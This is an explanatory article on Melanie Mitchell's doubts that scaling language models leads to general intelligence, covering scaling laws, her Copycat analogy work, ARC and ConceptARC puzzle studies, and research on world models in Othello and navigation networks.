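# Melanie Mitchell on whether scaling leads to general intelligence

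## The scaling hypothesis and Mitchell's starting position

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. (She is not Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher.) She is a prominent critic of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging present AI methods is enough to reach general intelligence. General intelligence has no agreed definition, but it roughly means an ability to learn and reason across the whole range of things people do, whereas a narrow system handles one kind of task. Mitchell does not deny that larger systems do more, but she disagrees with what people infer from that.

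### What grows and what improves

The hypothesis mostly concerns large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Mitchell describes the training in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the network's parameters, the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The process repeats many times, on web pages, books and transcripts. Further training on conversations, instructions and human ratings turns the predictor into a chatbot.

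Researchers measure how well the model predicts by its loss, or prediction error. They take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about a one in thirty chance, and a loss of 1.7 means a little under one in five. Loss is a separate measure from the share of questions a model gets wrong, and the two need not fall by the same percentage.

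Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out how this error changes with scale, by which they meant three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, that training uses up. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Error fell along a smooth curve as each quantity grew, provided the other two did not become the bottleneck. The shape of the network, deep and thin or shallow and wide, made little difference. For compute the curve was

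L = (C₀/C)^a, with a ≈ 0.05

where L is the error, C the compute and C₀ a constant fitted to the data. Multiply C by ten and L shrinks by a factor of 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. To halve the error, compute must grow by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, which is about a million. The exponent of 0.050 assumes that developers divide the compute well between model size and data. The raw runs, at a fixed batch size, gave 0.057, and with that figure halving the error takes only about 190,000 times the compute. A small change in the exponent matters a good deal over such distances.

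Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that, under this law, models improve steadily but need steeply increasing resources to do so. They also expected the law to fail eventually. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the error to zero, and their own formulas began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Later work revised the law by adding a floor below which error cannot fall, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and by recalculating how to divide computing power between parameters and data, as in DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022. With a floor in the formula, the arithmetic above applies only to the part of the error above the floor.

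All of this concerns compute used for training. Since 2024, "scale" has also come to include compute used while answering, which the 2020 formula has no term for. OpenAI released o1 that year, and LIMSWiki's *Large language model* notes that it generates long chains of thought before its final answer. Such systems are called reasoning models. The extra computation can be expensive. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, Mitchell cites an estimate of nearly $5,000 per task for o3, a successor to o1, on a set of grid puzzles.

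### From lower error to general intelligence

By 2022 a slogan was going round the field, which Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report as "Scale is all you need." The history of AI lent it some support. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, trace it in part to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson": in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods running on more and more compute eventually beat programs into which people had written their own knowledge of the task. Advocates seldom write out the whole argument from error curves to general intelligence. Reconstructed, it has three premises:

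1. Prediction error falls predictably as scale grows.
2. Lower error brings wider capabilities.
3. Enough capability of this kind amounts to general intelligence.

Premise 1 is the scaling law. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that anyone can test it, because the curve either keeps falling as the formula predicts or flattens out. They also call it uninteresting on its own, since lowering an average logarithm is not why people spend so much on compute.

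The usual argument for premise 2 is based on compression. A model cannot predict unseen text just by memorizing its training text, so it must learn regularities, and the most useful ones are those of the world the text describes. For example, a system that can do some physics can more easily predict the next line of a worked physics problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has similarly argued that good next-token prediction requires understanding the reality behind the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues were more careful in 2020, listing as an open question whether lower error would lead to better performance on language tasks.

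In broad terms it has. Mitchell writes that the language these models produce improved dramatically as developers enlarged the networks and their training text. But there is still no rule that connects a given error to a given ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that advocates do not name in advance which abilities will appear, or when, so no result could count against them. That is a fair complaint about premise 2 as a scientific hypothesis, though a developer can still bet that the next model will do more than the last.

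Mitchell mainly disputes premise 3. She can accept the scaling curve and a long list of new capabilities, and still ask whether such a list is what people mean by general intelligence. The question also bears on premise 2, because "capability" there often means only a high test score.

### Copycat and the 2019 book

Mitchell's reasons for doubt are older than language models. She recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that in college she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on logic, paradox and the mind, and then sought him out as an adviser. Together they built Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters. She received her doctorate in computer science from the University of Michigan in 1990.

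Mitchell gives a typical problem in her survey *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021): if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? The natural answer is pqrt, but a single example fits many rules. Huang (2018), in *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*, lists three answers for the string ijk: ijl, if the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor; ijd, if it is to replace the last letter with d; and abd, if it is to replace the whole string. For the string iijjkk, someone who applies the successor rule to the last letter gives iijjkl, while someone who sees three pairs treats each pair like a single letter and gives iijjll. Hofstadter calls this shift from letters to groups conceptual slippage. It is a small example of what Mitchell means by abstraction, which is drawing a general rule from a few cases and applying it to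 cases that look different.

Copycat finds its answers through many small programs called codelets, without a master procedure. According to *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox* (2020), the codelets act on the strings in a shared workspace. One codelet groups repeated letters, another records that b follows a, and another builds a bridge between a letter in one string and its counterpart in the next. A structure called the Slipnet steers which codelets run and where. When the bridges form a consistent analogy, the program constructs the answer. In a talk summarised in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), Mitchell compared the design to insect colonies and immune systems.

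Copycat is the opposite of scaling in almost every respect. Its domain is tiny, it has no mass of training text, and its designers supplied the concepts. This also weakens it as an argument, because it shows what flexible use of a concept might look like but not that anyone can build general intelligence by hand. Mitchell concedes that putting human psychology into programs was less successful than learning from data.

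Mitchell set out her wider view of the field in a 2019 book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Soon after it came out, she was asked in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Melanie Mitchell*, whether people could create intelligence without understanding their own minds. She said she would bet against it, at least without understanding them to some significant extent. She added that she could be wrong, and that brute-force methods based on big data and huge networks had already gone further than she expected. She saw no reason in principle why a machine could not be intelligent.

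### "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think"

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) is the fullest early statement of her case. She starts with the field's record of bad forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating AI to be solved within a generation. Enthusiasm and funding rose repeatedly and collapsed twice. Mitchell attributes this pattern partly to four fallacies about intelligence. The one most relevant to scaling is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

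Her examples are announcements in which journalists and companies hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps, in some cases first steps, towards something general. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. If the comparison holds, premise 3 fails even if the first two are true, because more improvement of the same kind would not lead to general intelligence, even slowly.

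Whether it holds is in dispute. Exposing a fallacy shows that a conclusion does not follow, not that it is false, and the monkey analogy is convincing only to someone who already believes that the route ends at the treetop. The three examples also differ. Deep Blue played only chess, whereas GPT-3 could write about almost anything after training on a single objective, so "narrow" describes GPT-3 poorly. Mitchell returned to the comparison in the 2026 Quanta interview, after an AI system had solved a long-standing geometry problem of Paul Erdős. She asked whether such successes mean that machines are on their way to taking over everything, or whether they resemble Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not have to lead to progress in other fields.

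The 2021 paper is stronger where Mitchell names what she thinks is missing. Following Dreyfus, she calls it common sense, by which she means the basic knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and other agents that infants have, and the ability to abstract from particular cases and draw analogies with past experience. She wrote that no one yet knew how to capture these in machines. She did not rule out that scale could supply them, and described it as still a matter of debate whether more layers and more data would produce understanding, "or whether something more fundamental is missing."

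A second fallacy is to assume that what is hard for people is hard in general, which makes a machine that masters Go or advanced mathematics seem close to general intelligence. But perception, conversation and walking down a crowded pavement, which people manage without thinking, have often been harder for machines. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence.

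She also criticizes the idea of scaling up hardware until it matches the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had noted that the brain has trillions of connections while the largest networks of the day had only billions, and was confident that "the hardware people will fix that." Mitchell objects that this reasoning rests on the assumption that intelligence is entirely in the brain and the body is only an accessory. Even without that objection, the number of connections in a system is a poor guide to what it has learned to do with them.

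### Performance and competence

The remaining fallacy is about names, and it leads to a distinction that much of Mitchell's later work relies on. Researchers give their tests names like "Reading Comprehension" or "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best machines had beaten the measured human score on several of these tests, which led to headlines about computers reading better than people. Mitchell replied that the tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after.

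Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance, here the score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. In the Quanta interview, Mitchell illustrates the difference with a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution. The student answers that problem perfectly but is lost when it is changed slightly, because they never learned the general principle.

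A machine can end up in the student's position in at least two ways. The first is by memorising answers. In the Yale Review essay, Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. Memorisation is less of a problem in exams for humans, because whoever sets a bar exam can assume that the candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet. The second way is by using a shortcut, a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer. One network classified skin lesions with high accuracy, but it was more likely to label a lesion "malignant" when a ruler appeared in the photograph, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

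Tests can also fail to detect an ability that is present. In her post on the NeurIPS keynote, Mitchell cites the psychologist Jean Piaget, who concluded that infants under about nine months do not know that a hidden toy still exists, because they do not search for it. Many later researchers think the infants do know but lack the memory or coordination to search. She gives a similar example from language models. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that some small models assigned probabilities that reflected a grasp of grammar, yet did badly when asked directly whether a sentence was grammatical. Critics of scaling who cite a failed test therefore need to be as careful as enthusiasts who cite a passed one.

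## Abstraction: do the models use general concepts?

A model can score well from memory or with a shortcut, so Mitchell runs experiments to try to find out what rule it is using. The hard part of abstraction is applying a rule to new cases, because only some of the rules that fit three examples also fit a fourth.

Most of these experiments use grid puzzles. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced a set of 1,000, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space that people may be born with. But a solver can get one ARC puzzle right without firmly grasping any particular concept. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell therefore made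 ConceptARC in 2023, a set of 480 easier puzzles with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". A solver who understands a concept should get most of its 30 puzzles right, while one who relies on a coincidental pattern should get only a few.

### One puzzle and four rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, compares the rules that people and AI models gave in words for ConceptARC puzzles. In one puzzle, the grid contains several coloured objects, and the solver must remove the top and bottom ones. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost the same rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by number of cells, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two in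 the list. OpenAI's o3 proposed deleting every object of the smallest size.

The colour numbers appear because researchers usually give models each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Someone looking at the picture never sees these digits. In the examples for this puzzle, the top and bottom objects happened to come first in Gemini's ordering, so its rule fitted. On the new grid they did not, and Gemini's answer was wrong. o3's rule did not fit all the examples.

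A bad rule can also produce a right answer. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule doesn't use position, but it gave the correct grid, so it would count as a success if only the grids were marked.

### From GPT-4 to o3

GPT-4 solved only 25% of the ConceptARC puzzles in the first tests. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) raised this to 33% with fuller instructions and a worked example, while people solved 91%. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images solved at most 25% of the 48 simplest puzzles, against 95% for people. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that neither version had robust abstraction at a human level.

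GPT-3 scored zero on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a preview of o3 had solved 76% of 100 unpublished ARC puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 88% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" but said o3 was not general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

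The result is mixed evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Using more compute to answer raised the score by 12 points, but it cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet argued that training a bigger GPT-4 on more data could not have produced this result, and that progress had required a new idea.

Mitchell responded within days in her post *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). She called the performance "quite amazing" but pointed out that ARC had appealed to her because a solver should need little training on the puzzles and little computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. In the post, she also withdrew her earlier description of o3's method as brute force. The model generates its lines of reasoning selectively, so "heuristic search" is a closer description.

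Mitchell still wanted to know whether o3 had found general concepts. She gave the example of a network that DeepMind trained to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The network scored very highly, but its play collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned links between pixels and moves without learning what a paddle is. Mitchell asked for tests that vary a puzzle, use a concept in different ways, or apply the concept in another domain.

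### Right grids and wrong rules

In a study first posted in October 2025 and since revised, Beger and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a rule as well as a grid. Team members then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that fit the examples, and rules that don't fit. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time. In over 90% of the cases they checked, the grid matched the stated rule. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence, but not proof, of how a model solved a puzzle.

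With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 drew the right grid for 77.1% of the puzzles, Gemini for 66.0% and Claude for 60.2%. Claude's score rises to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format count. People, who saw images, scored 73% on their first guess. The earlier human score of 91% comes from the same experiment but allowed three guesses. The new model scores count only the first guess, while GPT-4's 33% allowed three, so the improvement from GPT-4 to o3 is larger than it looks.

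Judged by grids alone, o3 had reached human level, but its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule more often than people's did. When the models could run Python code, o3 scored 75.6%, and about 27% of its correct grids came with such a rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Without Python, o3's share was about 32%.

The human figure is less certain than it appears, because the team could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and the original experimenters had collected no rules for incorrect ones. Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the human share of shortcuts to about 9%. The share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, if all the unclassified rules were shortcuts, which seems unlikely.

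People's rules more often mention objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mention cells, rows and values. But the models, unlike the people, were given rows of digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tried giving people the same digits. They reply that earlier claims of humanlike abstraction relied on scores from exactly this kind of input. That is a good reply to those claims, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the format.

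With images, by contrast, the scores understate the models' ability to abstract, because they also reflect problems with vision. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, misplaced objects slightly or confused colours.

### Letter strings and counting

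There had already been a similar dispute over letter-string puzzles, the kind that Copycat solved. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 matched human accuracy on them. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting training data, so they altered the puzzles, for example by shuffling the alphabet. If abc changes to abd in the normal alphabet, then xkw should change to xkb in an alphabet that begins x, k, w, b. A solver with a general idea of "the next letter" should be able to solve the altered puzzles, but GPT-3 did worse on them. Martha Lewis and Mitchell found a similar decline in their own tests.

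Webb and colleagues (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered puzzles test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar order. When they let GPT-4 count by running code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. Without code, it did significantly worse.

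In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell went on to use alphabets made of symbols, and added checks of whether a solver had understood the shuffled alphabets. They still concluded that the models' ability to generalise across variations is "significantly weaker than human cognition" (quoted in University of Amsterdam, *Why GPT can't think like humans*, 2025).

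Webb and colleagues seem to be right that GPT-4's difficulty with shuffled alphabets was in counting. If the difficulty disappears when GPT-4 uses code to count, it must have grasped the relation between the strings. But people counted without that help, and an idea of "next" that works reliably only in the ordinary alphabet is less general than people's. These studies tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show how reasoning models would perform.

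### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, made the kind of test that Mitchell had asked for. Someone who has worked out a rule should be able to use it in several ways, so they gave five newer models five tests for each of the 400 ARC training puzzles. In separate sessions, the model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it, with all five judgments correct
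- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

They also made 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training. The table shows the percentage of puzzles where each model drew the right grid in the ordinary way and the percentage where it passed all five tests. The "if independent" column is the product of the model's pass rates on the five tests.

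| Model | ARC: right grid | ARC: all five tests | ARC: all five, if independent | New puzzles: right grid | New puzzles: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

The fall from 63–89% to 21–58% is large, but much of it comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one, which would lower anyone's score. Gemini passed each separate test between 76% and 88% of the time, not far below its ordinary score. It passed all five more often than it would have if the results were independent, because it tended to fail on the same hard puzzles.

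Beger, Yi and Mitchell checked whether varied tests reveal more failures than repeated ones. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. One attempt at each of the five tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five attempts at a single test did so in 20.2%. Without the test of inventing a new pair, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. So most of these failures look like general unreliability, and only a few seem to come from switching between uses of a rule.

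Models sometimes fail to use a rule they can program. The paper's counts imply that when a model had written a program that passed all of a puzzle's original examples, it still failed to invent a valid new example pair in 7% (Gemini) to 22% (MiniMax) of cases. A person who could write the program would presumably find it easy to invent an example. The composite score also shows that the ordinary score can misrank models. Kimi drew the fewest correct grids but passed all five tests about as often as Claude.

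The researchers mostly used low reasoning effort. This does not by itself explain the gap, because the ordinary scores come from the same settings, but more effort would probably raise the results. Claude passed all five tests on 37.6% of the ARC puzzles with its thinking budget and on 21.8% without it.

The lack of a formal human comparison is more serious. For the new puzzles, the team checked only that at least one colleague of the puzzle's author could draw the right grid. Nobody measured how often people pass all five tests. On ConceptARC, people scored 73% on their first attempt. If they passed each of the five tests at that rate, and the tests were independent, they would pass all five only 21% of the time. They might do much better, but without a measurement it is unclear how far the models' 1–8% on the new puzzles falls short of human performance. The models also drew fewer correct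 grids on these puzzles. The puzzles may be harder, or the models may have trained on the public ones, and the study cannot determine which explanation is right.

### What the models represent

In all these experiments, researchers inferred a model's concepts from its answers. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, including Beger and Yi, also looked inside the networks. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts and gave them to models whose parameters are public. They recorded each network's internal activity after it had processed a puzzle's examples, and compared the patterns across puzzles.

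Puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, tended to have similar patterns, even when their rules and scenes were quite different. In the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle's pattern was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in up to 73.4% of comparisons (chance would be 50%). Restricting the comparison to puzzles that look alike lowered this only to 71.6%. For concepts such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%.

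This counts against the view that the models have only surface patterns, because "move the object" is a general concept, even if the puzzle's designer intended a different one. However, the evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter the internal patterns to see whether the answers changed.

These representations also did not make the models reliable. Each puzzle had ten test grids, and Qwen solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Again, requiring ten correct answers lowers any score, but a solver with the right rule should be able to apply it to the tenth grid about as well as to the first.

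Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%. An advocate of scaling could fairly say that more data fixed the problem here. For Mitchell this is a less satisfying solution, because the point of abstraction is to manage with a few examples.

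### When an unintended rule works

One of Claude's rules in the 2025 study shows why it is hard to say what counts as a failure. The task was to identify the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that fills the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. The rule fits all the examples and would also work on the puzzle's other test grids.

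Beger and colleagues describe such rules as a mismatch with the intended, humanlike rule, rather than as incorrect. The blogger Stephen Downes complains that the puzzles expect the solver to discern the author's intent. His complaint has some merit, since a few examples never determine a single rule. In Copycat's puzzle, ijd is as consistent with the example as ijl. If the task is only to find a rule that fits, Claude succeeded, and rather ingeniously.

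But people use abstractions to deal with new cases, where the two rules can give different answers. If a compact, fully visible shape is at the bottom of the stack, Claude's rule may pick the wrong one. Whether an unintended rule is a failure therefore depends on how well it works after such changes. Beger and colleagues made one change of this kind to the public ARC evaluation puzzles, replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the otherwise identical puzzles. This was a preliminary test of one model, and the model kept most of its accuracy, but a drop of about 14 points after a change of labels is hard to describe as merely a different way of thinking.

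This matters less in practice when people can check the answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Mitchell gives the example of Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures using statistical associations that nobody understands. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in the same article that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to object to how they do it. That is persuasive for mathematics and programming, where people can check a proof or a program. Mitchell wants models to get the right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them in other areas too. If nobody can check the answers, a rule that works by coincidence may go unnoticed until it fails.

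## World models and embodiment

Mitchell thinks that coping with new situations outside grid puzzles takes a world model, which is something larger than the ability to find a rule in a few examples. She set out her view of the evidence in two posts on 13 February 2025. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture what causes what and yield predictions. Her example is a photograph of a street with a woman on her phone, a man and a dog. A driver who sees this scene can guess what will happen next and work out what would happen if someone honked.

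A store of facts could not do this. Mitchell explains why with a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they help to answer. Applied to the solar system, the scale runs as follows:

- A look-up table answers only the questions already in it.
- A map also shows which planet is closest to the Sun.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow.
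- A simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

Mitchell compared some of what language models learn about words and places to a map, and their ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She knew of little evidence that the models have anything like a detailed causal simulator.

A collection of rules of thumb is harder to tell apart from a world model, because it can answer many of the same questions correctly. The network that took a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer had one such rule. A system with millions of them might rarely go wrong on familiar cases. Researchers have to look inside a network or test it on unfamiliar cases to find out which it has.

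### The Othello network

The best-known attempt to look inside a model is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The list of past moves therefore determines the position, but working it out takes some bookkeeping.

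Li and colleagues trained a small network, similar to a language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no rules or picture of a board. After training, its top choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02% on games that were not in its training data.

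They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A more powerful nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong at the network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A probe shows only that information is present in the network. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues altered the internal activity until the probe's output indicated that a single disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board.

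In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls being unimpressed at first. A nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board by itself from a compressed record of the moves, so its success might not depend on the network having done so. The test on the untrained network answers only part of this objection, since training could make the record of moves easier to decode.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and collaborators removed most of the remaining doubt. They trained linear probes to label the discs "mine" and "yours", depending on whose move it was, instead of "black" and "white". The probes were 99.5% accurate at the seventh layer, and a linear probe is too simple to compute the board state on its own. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

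### One model or many small rules

In mid-2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had set up agreed that the network encodes the board, but proposed that it does so with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of independent rules about small areas. One artificial neuron, for example, seemed to follow the rule that if someone has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs at B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Another seemed to follow the rule that B4 is empty if no one played there before A4, which is not always true. Some of the rules contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board.

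Mitchell likens this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She argues that if the students are right, the network's model is neither compressed nor abstract and could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

The two readings are more compatible than they sound. Li and Nanda showed that the network represents the board and uses that representation, while the students asked how the network computes it. A network could represent the board accurately but compute it inefficiently. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure, and counts the Othello results as evidence for one. Mitchell's definition also requires compression, and the students' findings are evidence that the network doesn't meet that requirement. A September 2025 overview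 in Quanta Magazine favored the bag-of-heuristics view, "at least so far as we know".

The larger board would be a good test, but it would be hard to run fairly. The network's vocabulary has only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, so it cannot even name a square on a bigger board. It would need new tokens and some practice with them, and the amount of practice it needed would be the interesting measurement. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes the general point that the crucial question is often whether good performance would extend beyond the test cases.

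### A map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for this kind of failure by studying networks' behavior rather than their internals. They turned taxi trips in Manhattan into turn-by-turn directions and trained networks to predict the next turn. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to encode the taxi's location.

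Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that the networks' routes implied. It looked little like Manhattan, with streets at physically impossible angles and flyovers passing above other streets. These defects also affected the networks' route planning, which broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented game to explain how a system can score so well with such a poor map. Players drop discs into any of seven columns that isn't full, and each column holds 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns fill up only towards the end. The researchers therefore look at longer sequences. The network should allow the same onward journeys after two routes that lead to the same corner, and different journeys after routes that lead to different corners, wherever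 the real streets differ.

They also prove that a network which allowed exactly the valid next steps in every situation would have recovered the whole map. Prediction error falls as networks grow, so an advocate of scaling could take encouragement from this result. But training reduces average error, and situations that are rare in the data, such as detours, contribute very little to that average, so a network can get close to perfect prediction and still be badly wrong about them.

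The Othello results give advocates of scaling a better argument. On the same tests, a network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. Li and colleagues had about 112,000 championship games for training, compared with 20 million random ones, and random play also reaches positions that experts avoid. More data, or more varied data, seems to have produced more coherent behaviour. Nanda's team studied the network trained on random games, and the students were following up that work. So a network can apparently behave coherently throughout a game even if its internal workings look like a loose collection of local rules.

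These networks were small and were trained on one narrow kind of sequence, so neither their failures nor their successes show whether a large language model has a world model. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, adds in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, but there is no reason to think that a description in words fully determines the physical world. He notes that people can play Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way.

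### What "yet" leaves open

In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that claims of abstract world models in language models were "not yet supported by strong evidence". She thought that people probably use a mixture of world models and rules of thumb too. She guessed that people have to form abstract models because their working memory, speed and energy are limited and their surroundings keep changing. Machines might need similar constraints to form them.

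If she is right, a larger network could be less likely to form abstractions, because it has room for more special rules. People who argue for scaling usually assume the opposite, that good prediction forces a model to compress. One reader replied to Mitchell that birds use their power far more efficiently than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes have so much power that it doesn't matter. This is a reasonable answer as long as the network's rules cover the cases that come up.

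In March 2026, Mitchell told the writer Benjamin Riley in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty requires one or more world models, and that analogy is very much part of this. She did not think large language models had that capacity "yet".

The "yet" separates her from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. It does not commit her to the scaling hypothesis, though, because her statement leaves open whether language models might acquire world models simply by growing, which would support the hypothesis, or only after someone changes how they learn.

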